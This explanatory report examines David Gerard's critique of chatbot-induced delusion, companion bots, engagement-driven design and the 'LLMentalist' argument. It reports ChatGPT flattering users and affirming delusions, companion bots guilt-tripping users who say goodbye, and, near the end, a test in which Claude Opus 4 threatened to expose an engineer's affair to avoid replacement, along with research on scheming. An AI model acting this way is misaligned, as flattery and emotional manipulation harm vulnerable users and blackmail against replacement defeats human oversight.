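# David Gerard on chatbot-induced delusion and the harms of AI companions

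## Who David Gerard is and what was reported in 2025

David Gerard is an Australian IT systems administrator and writer who lives in London and publishes *Pivot to AI*, a blog, podcast and video series hostile to the AI industry. In 2025 newspapers and technology sites began to report that ChatGPT and similar programs had led some users into delusion, and a few into psychiatric hospitals. Critics of the industry offer two explanations that readers associate with Gerard. One is that companies design chatbots to keep people using them for as long as possible, and the other is that people habitually treat a text-producing program as a person. Both are claims about cause, so the details of the cases matter.

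Gerard, born in Perth in 1967, became known as a critic of cryptocurrency. His first book, *Attack of the 50-foot Blockchain* (2017), criticized bitcoin for its energy use, the number of exchanges hackers had robbed, and its failure to lift anyone out of poverty. *Libra Shrugged* (2020) covered Facebook's plan for its own currency and how central banks reacted. He has also edited Wikipedia as a volunteer since its early days.

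Gerard's writing on AI grew out of his writing on crypto. In June 2023 his blockchain blog published an article titled "Crypto collapse? Get in loser, we're pivoting to AI", and the first post on the new site followed on 22 June 2024. The account of his views below relies on the hosts' notes to his interviews and on the podcast's public episode listings, which give titles, dates and sources but not his arguments.

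Gerard criticises generative AI and the money behind it. The hosts of the podcast Stupid Sexy Privacy summarised their conversation with him as being about how the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam paid for by venture capitalists. The Australian journalist Stilgherrian titled an October 2024 interview with him "AI Just Doesn't Work" and added the joking tag "#NotAllAI". The tag has some basis, since Gerard complained in a March 2025 headline that the British government had cut the funding of an "actually-working" anti-cancer AI. In August 2025 he expected the bubble to last until 2027.

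"Just doesn't work" is now a poor description of what the software can do. That matters less for the delusion cases, which if anything require a chatbot that writes well enough to persuade.

### What kind of source Pivot to AI is

Gerard promises "the latest foolishness from the AI bubble, every weekday" in his series *Pivot to AI*. Its motto, "It can't be that stupid, you must be prompting it wrong", parodies the answer critics get from AI enthusiasts. In 2025 the series came out daily. Most episodes run three to nine minutes, and most comment on other people's reporting. Donations and merchandise help pay for the series, so most of its audience already agrees with him.

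Gerard's tone is openly polemical. Gerard (2025) titled the 15 October episode of *Pivot to AI* "AI is not popular, and AI users are unpleasant asshats". The episode was based on a study of web-browsing data and personality traits. In the subtitle, he wrote that science had now shown "what you thought was only 99% true" to be true.

Gerard does not accept every study that suits him. Three weeks earlier he had criticized a *Nature* paper whose finding on AI and dishonesty would have supported his case, and said in his title that the paper did not show it. MyPodcastData's *Explore every episode of the podcast Pivot to AI*, an index of the series, also lists some first-hand work, such as a test of Google's video generator and an account of fighting off AI companies' scraper bots on servers he helps to run. None of this work concerns mental health. His episodes on that subject are commentary,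 so they show what he thinks but are not evidence of what happened to anyone.

### Chatbots, companion bots and "AI psychosis"

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations. An article linked in Stilgherrian's notes to *The 9pm S-Bend of Technology with David Gerard* (2026) describes LLMs as "giant mathematical functions" that take in a sequence of numbers and give out a number. Software first cuts the text into short pieces and assigns each a number. The model then scores the possible next pieces, the software picks one and adds it to the end, and the process repeats until the reply is complete. Companies train the model further, partly on people's ratings of its answers, so that its continuations read like a helpful assistant's replies.

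At each turn, the model works from as much of the conversation so far as fits in its input. If a user has spent a week developing the idea that he has found a new kind of mathematics, that week is part of the input, and the model is likely to continue developing the idea. Training on ratings can reinforce this, since people tend to rate agreement highly. The result is what researchers call sycophancy, in which the chatbot agrees with and flatters the user whether or not the user is right.

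A companion bot is a chatbot designed or used as a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell chatbots for this purpose, but people also use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT this way. When OpenAI replaced its model GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users lost personas they had shaped over months of conversation. *Why am I sad when my AI goes away?* (Krotoski and Fong, 2025) describes reactions ranging from irritation at the lack of warning to distress. This kind of attachment differs from delusion, because a person may grieve for a chatbot while understanding what it is.

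The press uses "AI psychosis" to describe delusions that begin or worsen during heavy chatbot use. It is not a diagnosis. In medicine, psychosis means a loss of contact with reality, and its signs include hallucinations, disordered thinking and delusions. Delusions are false beliefs that a person keeps despite the evidence, and the press accounts are mostly about these. The term also implies that AI caused the delusions, which is disputed. Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues (2025), psychiatrists in San Francisco who published a case of new-onset psychosis, wrote that it remained unclear to what extent the reported cases were new illness or existing illness made worse.

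### The cases

Morgan Sung, who hosts a technology podcast for the Californian broadcaster KQED, says these delusions often begin with something much more ordinary, such as asking a chatbot the big questions people might once have taken to a priest. *Rolling Stone* published accounts of spiritual cases like these in May 2025. The following month, reports by the technology site Futurism made the subject widely known.

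Futurism reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré published the first of them on 10 June. One woman said her former husband had begun calling ChatGPT "Mama", posting about himself as the messiah of a new AI religion and tattooing himself with symbols the program had generated. In another exchange, ChatGPT told a man that the FBI was targeting him and that he could reach secret CIA files with his mind. It also compared him to Jesus and steered him away from psychiatric help.

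Her second article, on 28 June, was about people whose families or the police had put them in hospital or jail. One man had asked ChatGPT for help with a permaculture and building project. Within about twelve weeks he believed he had created a sentient AI and "broken" mathematics and physics. He stopped sleeping, lost weight and lost his job. His wife and a friend came back from an errand to find him with a rope around his neck, and he ended up in a psychiatric hospital against his will. His wife said he had no history of mania, delusion or psychosis.

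A second man, in his early forties, began using ChatGPT for office tasks in a stressful new job. In only ten days he came to believe that the world was in danger and that he had to save it. When the emergency services arrived, he had a moment of clarity and admitted himself.

Other people in the same article were already ill. A woman who had managed bipolar disorder with medication for years stopped taking it and declared herself a prophet. A man with schizophrenia began what he believed was a romance with Microsoft's Copilot, which produced declarations of love. He also stopped taking his medication. Police later arrested him, and he went from jail to a mental health facility.

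Much of this comes from spouses and friends, often unnamed, and is supported by extracts from the chats. They can reliably report what a person did and when, but are much less able to judge what would have happened without the chatbot. A person sliding into mania, for example, may well start talking to a chatbot all night because of the mania. The mix of cases is still informative because it includes both people with a known illness and people whose families knew of none. When John Moe of the podcast Depresh Mode (2025) interviewed Dupré in September, he opened with a *Wall Street Journal* report of a man in Connecticut who had killed his mother and himself.

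The evidence for Allan Brooks's case is much better, because he kept the transcript and gave it to reporters. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman reported his story in *The New York Times* on 8 August 2025. Brooks, a corporate recruiter in his late forties from near Toronto with no history of mental illness, asked ChatGPT in May to explain pi after his son had watched a video about it. He said the usual approach seemed too flat for a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the insight. Over the next three weeks, in about 300 hours of conversation, he and ChatGPT developed a theory called "chronoarithmics", in which numbers are not fixed but emerge over time.

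According to ChatGPT's replies, the theory had practical uses, above all breaking the encryption that protects payments and communications. Brooks believed this and wrote to warn security experts and government agencies. But he also asked more than fifty times for some kind of check on whether this was real, and each time ChatGPT replied that it was. When he asked whether he sounded crazy, it replied that he did not sound even remotely crazy.

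The episode ended after Brooks described the discovery to another chatbot, Google's Gemini, which put the chance that it was real at close to zero. He took this answer back to ChatGPT, whose first replies defended the theory, but later ones said it was not what ChatGPT had claimed. The mathematician Terence Tao, who looked at the material for the *Times*, saw that it mixed the precise technical meanings of terms with their looser everyday meanings.

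Gemini's answer does not prove that Gemini was the safer product. Gemini was given the theory in a new conversation, while ChatGPT was continuing one in which it had treated the theory as true for weeks. That fits the mechanism described above, and it suggests that a chatbot deep in a long conversation is unreliable at assessing that conversation.

Geoff Lewis's case differs from the others because the only evidence is what he posted in public. Lewis runs the investment firm Bedrock, an early backer of OpenAI. In mid-July 2025 he posted a video and a series of messages on X about a hidden "non-governmental system". He said it isolated people, made them look unstable and had harmed thousands, twelve of whom had died. He wrote that ChatGPT had independently recognised the pattern, and he attached its output as confirmation.

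The output took the form of classified files, with entry numbers and access levels. Lewis appears to have mistaken this fiction for real findings, but readers soon noticed its resemblance to the SCP Foundation, a website where volunteers write horror stories as the records of an imaginary secret agency. If the training data included text of that kind, a chatbot would be likely to answer prompts about sealed records and hidden systems with files in that style.

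This Week in Startups' *Thinking Machines' RECORD seed round, VC Geoff Lewis, and MORE* (2025) listed Lewis's "peculiar" posts as a topic by 17 July, and Futurism then reported that people in his industry feared for his health. No doctor has commented publicly on Lewis, and that month's reporting doesn't include an outcome. His posts do show that someone with money and familiarity with the AI business can still misread a chatbot.

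### Which stories Gerard covered

The listings include no episode about any of these people. The index of episodes is complete from 14 May to 22 June 2025, which suggests that Gerard did not cover Futurism's first article in that period. In the days after 10 June, he covered a ChatGPT outage, Disney's lawsuit against an image generator, Meta's investment in a data company and an app that published its users' private chats.

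Absence from the listings means very little for Futurism's second article, Lewis's posts and the *Times* story on Brooks, because all three fall in periods when the listings have gaps. The gaps run from 23 June to 4 July, from 12 July to 14 August, from 18 August to 23 September and through most of November. Later episodes link back to some episodes from the missing weeks, and none of these links concerns delusion, but they are a small sample. It is unknown whether Gerard covered the three stories, so this report includes them as background.

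Companion bots are another matter. MyPodcastData's *Pivot to AI* page and the other listings include four episodes that bear directly on them.

| Date (2025) | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 5 June | "Generative AI runs on gambling addiction: just one more prompt, bro!" | "Vibe coding and chatbot girlfriends", in the words of the subtitle |
| 29 September | "Friend AI fails to make friends" | A $99 pendant sold as a companion |
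| 16 October | "AI boyfriend users radicalise against OpenAI — and self-host their chatbot companions" | Users who moved their companions to machines of their own |
| 17 October | "ChatGPT sales flat, Altman offers OpenAI adult chat" | OpenAI's plan to allow erotic conversation |

The September episode of Gerard's *Pivot to AI* mocks a product that people did not want, while the October episodes concern companions that people wanted very much. The September episode is listed with the subtitle "and everyone hates it on sight", and its sources include a *Wired* review headed "I Hate My Friend".

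The episode of 17 October also comes closest to the delusion reports. Its sources include a post by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who wrote that the company had made ChatGPT restrictive out of caution about mental health and would now relax the restrictions. Gerard attributed the plan to money, mentioning it alongside flat sales in his title.

Gerard's gambling episode came out five days before Futurism's first article, so he cannot have devised the comparison to explain the people in that article. He made it as a general argument about why people keep prompting, with programmers and "chatbot girlfriends" as the examples. He was still linking to the episode in April 2026, under an episode on leaked source code from Anthropic's programming tool.

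## Engagement-driven design and the comparison with gambling

Gerard's gambling episode of 5 June 2025 runs seven minutes. Its subtitle mentions "vibe coding", which means telling a chatbot what a program should do and accepting the software it writes, often without reading the code. According to MyPodcastData, his sources included Wikipedia's article on the Barnum effect (the tendency to believe that a statement that fits almost anyone is about oneself), an essay titled "Is GenAI Digital Cocaine?" and *Hooked*, Nir Eyal's manual for designers who want customers to keep coming back. The comparison with gambling is older than chatbots. 404 Media's *how the world became a casino* points out that reporters on technology addiction have for years turned to Natasha Dow Schüll's *Addiction by Design*, a study of slot machines and the people who make and play them.

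Gerard has kept using the idea, mostly about programmers. In July 2025 he linked to the earlier episode below a new one about a study by the AI evaluator METR, in which programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. That result applies only to the tools of early 2025, but it fits the analogy, since gamblers also remember their wins. Stilgherrian lists "the addictive nature of chatbots" as a topic of the 2026 interview and links to a summary of Eyal's model and to a February 2026 post whose writer thought users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, sounded like addicts.

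Gerard was more explicit the same month on *Hater Season* (2026), an episode of the technology critic Ed Zitron's podcast Better Offline. He suggested that the most fervent AI enthusiasts once saw the bot do one thing really well and never got over it. The machine-made transcript does not identify the speakers, but the theory appears to be Gerard's. It describes a single early win, which is a little different from a reward that keeps coming at unpredictable intervals.

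### Eyal's four steps

Eyal worked in video games and advertising, and explains his method in *The Hooked Model*, a post on his blog, Nir and Far. He argues that a product becomes a habit when people repeatedly go through four steps.

1. **Trigger.** At first something outside the user prompts the visit, such as an email or an app icon. Later a feeling is enough. In a talk at SMU, a university in Singapore, Eyal named boredom, loneliness, fatigue, stress and anxiety as such feelings.
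2. **Action.** The user does something simple, like clicking on a picture. The designer makes it as easy as possible.
3. **Variable reward.** The user gets something, but cannot tell in advance what. Eyal's example is a fridge. Nobody keeps opening the door to see the light come on, but people would if a different treat appeared each time.
4. **Investment.** The user puts in time, data, effort or money, which makes the product work better on the next visit and harder to leave.

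This example, which is not Gerard's, illustrates how a session with a companion bot could go through the steps. A man who has just moved to a new city feels lonely at eleven at night. He opens the app and types a greeting, which takes less effort than ringing a friend and won't wake anyone. Most of the replies are pleasant but forgettable. Then the bot jokes about his sister's wedding, which he mentioned last week, and he likes the joke enough to keep typing in the hope of another. Before going to sleep, he describes a row at work and sets the bot's personality to be more sarcastic. The app stores both, so tomorrow's conversation will suit him better, and a rival app would have to start from nothing.

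The comparison with gambling combines two claims. The first is that users keep prompting because the answers vary in quality and the next one might be good. The second is that companies choose designs because those designs increase use.

Either could be true without the other. A casino sets the odds on its machines, but a chatbot's answers vary whether or not anyone wants them to, because the software picks among likely continuations and the model makes mistakes. AI companies spend a great deal of money making answers more reliable, which should make chatbots less compelling if variation is what hooks people. A company that cared only about how much people used its chatbot might do better by making every answer pleasant.

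### How training on approval produces flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o much more sycophantic, and withdrew the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this can happen.

Engineers begin with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it further on examples of ideal answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the engineers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. How the model ends up behaving depends on how much weight each signal gets.

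For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is useful because a thumbs-down usually means something was wrong with the answer, but it can also reward agreement. OpenAI believed that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

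OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Some of its expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it liked it. The company followed the users' feedback, which it later called the wrong decision.

All of this could have happened without anyone at OpenAI wanting a chatbot that flatters its users. The charge that OpenAI built one unintentionally is milder than the charge that it deliberately built an addictive product, and much better documented. The withdrawn update also doesn't explain the three weeks of praise Allan Brooks received for chronoarithmics. Brooks asked his question about pi in May, after OpenAI had gone back to a version it described as more balanced, so the problem was not confined to one bad release.

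In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured how widespread sycophancy was across 11 models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, the models endorsed what the user had done 47% more often than human advisers did. The researchers also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

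Next they tested the effect on people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about an invented dispute along with a flattering or an unflattering AI response. In another, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot set up either to flatter them or not. Those who used the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the others did, and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair things. They also rated its answers 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, reporting three experiments with 2,405 participants and a similar gap between models and humans, of 49%.

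The researchers deliberately chose fairly low-stakes quarrels, and feeling more in the right about a quarrel is much less extreme than believing one is the messiah. Participants also reported their willingness to use the chatbot again on a questionnaire, which may not match what people do. But the assignment was random, so the flattery caused the change in people's judgement, and they liked it. One would expect a company that trains a chatbot on what people like to get roughly this kind of flattery.

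### Do companies optimise for time spent?

AI companies can reply that training a model on approval is different from training it to keep people online. OpenAI's description gives this some support, because the signals it lists are about the answers and not the length of sessions. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the affair, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Companies can also argue that every message from a customer on a flat monthly fee adds to their computing costs, so they want that customer to renew rather than to stay online for another three hours.

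That reply isn't fair, because use played a part in the decision to release a model. When OpenAI tried out updates on a small group of users, it looked at "usage patterns" alongside thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side comparisons. A company can leave time spent out of the training and still release whichever candidate people use most. Long-term satisfaction is also hard to measure without looking at who comes back. The argument from flat fees gets weaker once a chatbot carries advertising, which earns more the more people look at it. OpenAI has begun testing adverts in ChatGPT, which Gerard covered in April 2026 as a sign that the company was desperate for money.

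### Companion apps and the long goodbye

The most direct evidence on design comes from companion apps. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how the apps' bots reply when a user says goodbye. They had GPT-4o play the user, exchange four messages with the bot and then say it was leaving. They did this 200 times on each of six popular apps and sorted the replies by hand.

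On five of the six apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were attempts to keep the user from leaving. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz, with Character.ai at 26.5% and Replika at 31%. Some of these replies complained that the user was leaving too soon, some implied that the bot would suffer, and some described physically holding the user back. Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no such replies.

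The researchers tested such lines with their own bot. They had 1,161 adults chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. When the bot replied with a plain farewell, people stayed another 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 messages. When it said "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.60. Curiosity explained much of this increase. The pushier lines also kept people typing, partly because they were angry and told the bot off. Enjoyment did not explain the effect of any of the lines. In the conversations that continued, about three quarters of the participants repeated that they were leaving.

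The participants were in a paid study, and an extra minute and a half does not amount to addiction. The tactics may not be good business either, since in a further experiment they made people more inclined to give up the app and speak badly of it. It is also unclear to what extent anyone designed the lines. Users write many of the characters on Character.ai, and a model trained on enough romantic fiction could produce a clingy goodbye without instructions. Flourish does show that an app can operate without such lines.

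*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a notice in which Character.ai warns people deleting their accounts that they will lose their characters, their chats and "the love that we shared". The notice is a pop-up in the app's interface rather than a bot's reply, so the company is responsible for the wording in a way that it may not be for a character's goodbye.

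### Heavy use and loneliness

Shen and colleagues studied people who said they were addicted to chatbots. They searched 14 Reddit forums for posts and comments written between ChatGPT's release and April 2025, before the delusion stories made the news, and analysed 334 entries. UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports that they presented the results at CHI, a major conference on how people use computers.

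The largest group, with 125 entries, described becoming absorbed in role-play with fictional characters. Another 86 entries described attachment to a companion, and 13 described compulsively asking questions. Of the 197 entries that mentioned symptoms, 55% described chatbots taking over the person's thoughts, 32% described conflict with work, school or other parts of life, and 23% described failed attempts to cut down. One person kept deleting the app and downloading it again.

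These figures cannot show how common chatbot addiction is, because the researchers searched for posts about it. Some critics doubt that it exists at all, citing a lack of evidence that it impairs people's lives. Shen and colleagues present these accounts as an answer to the critics, but the answer is partial because nobody examined the people who wrote the accounts.

Loneliness came up in 23 entries as a reason people had turned to a companion. One person had gone years without kind human contact before finding a chatbot. Another felt good while using one but lonely again afterwards. These accounts are consistent both with lonely people using chatbots heavily and with heavy use keeping people lonely, and both may be true of the same person.

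Moderate use may well help. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier work to show that companions can relieve loneliness. In one data set from that work, 314 people chatted with a bot for 15 minutes a day for a week. In March 2025 Platformer's *How chatbots could spark the next big mental health crisis* described a study in which ChatGPT's voice mode reduced both loneliness and emotional dependence, with diminishing returns at heavier use. Diminishing returns don't amount to harm, but they are a poor argument for a product that encourages hours of use at a time.

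### A slot machine that always pays

The comparison with gambling has an obvious weakness, because a flattering chatbot rewards the user every time. By Eyal's reasoning, that predictability should make it as dull as the fridge light, yet people get hooked on it.

Shen and colleagues found agreeableness in 13 entries, including one by a person with low self-esteem who got "complimented endlessly". They describe the appeal as "predictable and resolute positivity". They call the wider pattern the "AI Genie", meaning that users can get exactly what they want with hardly any effort. This is close to the opposite of a slot machine, which rewards people unpredictably. Earlier researchers had proposed unpredictable answers as an addictive feature, but Shen and colleagues don't include them among the design features they link to their three types of addiction. One person did blame the endless variety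 of new responses.

Eyal's fridge example offers a defence of the comparison with gambling, because the treat in it also comes every time and only the kind of treat changes. A chatbot's praise is likewise always favourable and never worded quite the same. But if novelty alone counts as variable reward, then newspapers and friends provide it too, and the comparison no longer identifies anything particular to gambling.

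The gambling comparison works better for programmers. Generated code either runs or doesn't, and when it fails, they are tempted to prompt again. But if failure is part of what keeps people prompting, better tools should be less compelling. Coding tools had improved a lot by February 2026, yet the post that Stilgherrian linked, from that month, contained a complaint that people talked about Claude Code like addicts. That is only one post, and whether failure has this effect is worth testing properly.

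For companion users, steady relief is the simpler explanation. Shen and colleagues found people using chatbots to relieve loneliness and stress. Psychologists call it negative reinforcement when people repeat something because it takes away a bad feeling, and the relief doesn't have to be uncertain for this to happen. The "digital cocaine" in Gerard's list of sources may be a better comparison here than the gambling in his title.

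The slot machine comparison fits the delusion cases worst. Brooks got the same answer every time he asked whether his discovery was real. He kept going because he believed it, which is not why people play slot machines.

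## Treating chatbots as persons

A lonely person who finds relief in a companion bot usually feels that someone is there. Gerard's sources for the gambling episode include an essay about what causes that feeling, *The LLMentalist Effect*, which the web developer Baldur Bjarnason published on his site Software Crisis in July 2023. Bjarnason argued that a chatbot seems intelligent for the same reason that a psychic seems to read minds, which is that the listener supplies the meaning. The source list on MyPodcastData also includes the Terence Eden blog post that gave Bjarnason the idea.

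### How cold reading works

Psychics use cold reading to appear to know things about a stranger. This technique depends largely on the Barnum effect, which the psychologist Bertram Forer demonstrated in the late 1940s. He gave his students a personality test and handed each what he said was an individual profile. Every profile had the same text, and the students rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5 on average.

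Bjarnason's example of such a statement is "you tend to be hard on yourself". Psychics also tell people they have both a trait and its opposite, such as being calm but capable of great anger. Another technique is to ask "you don't play the piano?", because the psychic can claim to have guessed correctly whatever the answer is.

Suppose a nurse tells a chatbot that she is thinking of leaving her job. It replies that she has spent years looking after other people, that part of her wonders whether anyone noticed, and that she is readier for a change than she thinks. She remembers working last Christmas without being thanked, and feels understood. But the reply didn't mention Christmas, and a teacher or a social worker would have found it just as fitting.

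Bjarnason divides the psychic's performance into six steps and matches each to something that happens with a chatbot.

| Step | At a psychic's show | With a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Audience | Most people who come already believe | Most people who keep using it are enthusiasts |
| 2. Setting | Everyone "knows" that spirits are hard to hear, which excuses mistakes | Hype promises something close to a mind, and talk of "early days" and "hallucinations" excuses mistakes |
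| 3. First contact | The psychic says something likely to fit somebody in a row of seats, and somebody reacts | Most users take the first answer and leave, but some start a conversation |
| 4. Test | The psychic tries a burst of statements that sound specific and fit many people | The user takes a statistically likely reply as a thoughtful response to them |
| 5. Loop | Each reaction guides the next guess | Each reply prompts another question, and the user becomes more convinced |
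| 6. Result | The customer leaves believing in the psychic's powers | The user decides that the chatbot thinks |

Bjarnason thought that training made the effect stronger. Companies pay people to rank a model's answers, and he reasoned that these workers mostly judge tone because they are badly paid and seldom have time to check facts. Companies then use the rankings to train a second model, which scores the chatbot's output and can only reward what sounds accurate. He concluded that they had built a "mechanical mentalist" by accident, since he doubted that the industry was good enough at software to have planned it.

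Bjarnason says that intelligence is no protection, and that people who think they are too clever to be fooled use their cleverness to explain why the trick must be real. That would fit Geoff Lewis, and also the engineers Gerard and Zitron discussed on Better Offline, where one of them described the enthusiasts as previously very competent.

The idea appealed to other critics. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *LLMs aren't very bright. Why are so many people fooled?*, called the analysis "both damning and correct". Bjarnason, its author, had been less sure at first, and wrote in *'The LLMentalist Effect', and other links* that he had kept convincing himself it was "too dumb to be true". His references are mostly encyclopedia entries and guides to cold reading, and he did not test the idea on chatbot users.

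*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) reports an experiment that supplies some of the missing evidence. The researchers showed people invented predictions about their own behaviour, supposedly from an AI, astrology or a personality test. Participants generally found all three kinds convincing, but those who received negative predictions were less likely to think them valid. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) compares this preference for positive predictions with sycophancy in LLMs. The experiment is good evidence that people can find a chatbot's fortune-telling convincing, but much weaker evidence about how they judge its answers on tax or plumbing, where the Barnum effect hardly applies.

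### Answers that the user can check

Suppose the nurse now pastes in two job contracts and asks which has the longer notice period. The chatbot answers that the second does, with three months compared to four weeks in the first. This answer is useless to a teacher with different contracts, and the nurse can check it in a minute.

Bjarnason calls chatbot replies "statistically generic", and I think this is where the argument goes wrong.

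A psychic's statement is generic because it is likely to be true of most people, whereas a model's reply is likely to follow the exact text of the prompt. If the nurse changes a number in one contract, the answer should change too.

Marcus Ranum made the case from experience in *A psychic's con*, his December 2025 reply to Bjarnason on Freethought Blogs. He rejected the choice Bjarnason offered between a new kind of mind that nobody understands and an illusion in the user's head. Engineers, he suggested, might have imitated parts of what minds do well enough to get similar results. He compared this to a board game, which goes on just the same if players use a phone app in place of dice.

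Ranum had been polishing a Japanese-style blade, with horrible results. According to ChatGPT, the stones he had learned to use on one steel were wrong for this one, and it listed alternatives at various prices. A human teacher agreed the next day. Another time, when he couldn't work out how to cut an object into three parts in Blender, a 3D modelling program, ChatGPT gave him the right commands.

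Some of his evidence is weaker than he thinks. When he reported that the pattern in the steel had suddenly appeared, ChatGPT replied that this was supposed to happen around now, which it could have said without knowing anything about steel. He also had it describe him and found the result brutal and true, but people often find generic descriptions of themselves accurate, as Forer's students did. The Blender commands are much better evidence, because wrong commands would have failed.

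By 2026 the case for models' abilities no longer depends on anecdotes like these. Models write software that runs, and mathematical proofs that a separate program checks line by line. A user's wish to believe cannot affect that check. Whether or not this counts as thinking, the ability is real, and Bjarnason's broad claim that the appearance of reasoning is only a trick no longer holds. He is still right on the narrower point that people readily find a personality and personal insight in fluent text.

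One commenter on Ranum's post disagreed with him after trying to get a picture of a dragon from ChatGPT. The dragon faced left, but when he asked whether it faced right, ChatGPT answered yes. It gave the correct direction only after he had it follow a line from the eye through the snout. He concluded that ChatGPT was a more complicated version of ELIZA, though its false answer about the dragon was specific. ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program, matched patterns in what people typed and gave them an illusion of understanding.

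The delusion cases have the same feature. ChatGPT gave Allan Brooks a named theory with supposed uses in codebreaking, which is much more specific than telling him that he is hard on himself, so the Barnum effect does not explain why he accepted it. He more likely accepted it because chatbots are often right about technical matters and he could not check this one himself. Another commenter told Ranum that he was steering ChatGPT in useful directions, and that someone who typed in wild conspiracy theories would get less useful replies.

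### Losing GPT-4o

The withdrawal of GPT-4o is a rough test of how much of a chatbot's apparent personhood users supply themselves. OpenAI removed the model when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, but had to bring it back after the backlash that Garbage Day's *The AI boyfriend ticking time bomb* describes. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

Users of GPT-4o were attached to a manner of writing that was really in its output, though they imagined a person behind it. Many noticed at once that GPT-5 wrote differently. Some grieved for a friend, but Language Log (2025) also described complaints about sterile writing and about working methods that had stopped working. Users called the new model an "overworked secretary". If they had projected everything they valued onto GPT-4o, they could have done the same with GPT-5, which also wrote fluent replies.

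Bjarnason could fairly reply that a psychic's regular customers would not accept a colder psychic either, but this means the performance matters as well as the audience.

People also mourned models other than GPT-4o. On 2 August, days before GPT-5 came out, about 200 people held a funeral in a San Francisco warehouse for Claude 3, a family of models that Anthropic had shut off. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a eulogist who wondered whether "everything I am" came from listening to one of the models. Some of the mourning was presumably performative.

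Other users say a chatbot helped them. Freethought Blogs' *Can AI treat loneliness?* (2025) quotes a Reddit user who opened ChatGPT while crying, with nobody else to talk to, and found it could explain feelings the user could not. The post also cites experiments in which people rated replies lower when they knew a machine had written them. It concludes that anyone who takes comfort from a chatbot must at some level think it sentient.

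That doesn't follow, because a lower rating can still be above zero, and people take comfort from novels and diaries without thinking that the books care about them. The Reddit user called the experience "kind of scary", which people wouldn't normally say about an ordinary friend. 18Forty, which calls AI a "psychic-in-a-box", quotes its intern Ava Eden on how she sat down to waste half an hour with a chatbot and ended up considering her doubts and fears. The title of her essay, "AI Has No Soul—So Why Did I Bare Mine?", shows that she confided in the chatbot even though she knew what it was.

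The podcast Science Vs mentions a study of 1,000 users of the companion app Replika, 30 of whom said it had saved their lives. It contrasts this with correlational studies in which heavy users were lonelier. Nobody knows what would have happened to those 30 people without the app. The families' accounts of delusion have the same uncertainty, so a critic who accepts them should not dismiss the users' accounts.

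### Gerard on blackmail and scheming

Gerard is as scornful of talk about malicious chatbots as he is of talk about loving ones. In May 2025 Anthropic published the results of a test in which its model Claude Opus 4 played an assistant at a fictional company. The model had access to emails showing that the company would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. In the title of his 25 May episode, Gerard wrote that this happened "because Anthropic asked for a story of robot blackmail", and he added "Again." as the subtitle.

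He had made the same argument in December 2024 about tests by Anthropic and the evaluation group Apollo Research. His headline mocked the researchers for being surprised that a chatbot lies when told to. On 18 September 2025 he covered OpenAI's work on scheming, in which a model pursues a hidden goal while appearing to cooperate. He titled the episode "OpenAI fights the evil scheming AI! — which doesn't exist yet". His "yet" leaves open the possibility that it will exist later, and a title from September 2025 is not evidence about the models of late 2026.

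Gerard's objection to treating models as persons extends to the text that "reasoning" models write before they answer. For a June 2025 episode, he cited a paper whose title tells readers to stop anthropomorphising that text.

The idea of a robot uprising is also old. Stilgherrian says his October 2024 interview with Gerard put it "into its cultural context", and links to Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the 1920 play that gave English the word "robot" and ends with human extinction. In early 2026 newspapers reported that bots on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, were discussing a rebellion. On Better Offline one speaker, apparently Gerard, compared the bots to untrained dogs running around a park. The other, apparently Zitron, thought the people anthropomorphising every post looked like cases of AI psychosis.

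These positions are consistent, because a chatbot that is not a person can neither love its user nor blackmail an engineer.

### Faulty product or alignment problem

This view lets someone take chatbot harm seriously while rejecting arguments that AI could wipe out humanity. When a chatbot encourages a delusion, the critic can blame the company that trained it, gave it a friendly manner and sold it, without supposing that the program has intentions, just as one can blame a manufacturer when a faulty heater burns down a house. Lawyers for the mother of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who died after months of talking to a Character.ai bot, made a similar argument in court.

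It also keeps the blame off the user. In *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, the psychiatrist Amandeep Jutla cites Weizenbaum and the case that Pierre and colleagues published. As the title suggests, teaching people that chatbots aren't persons can become a way to excuse the companies that make them seem like persons.

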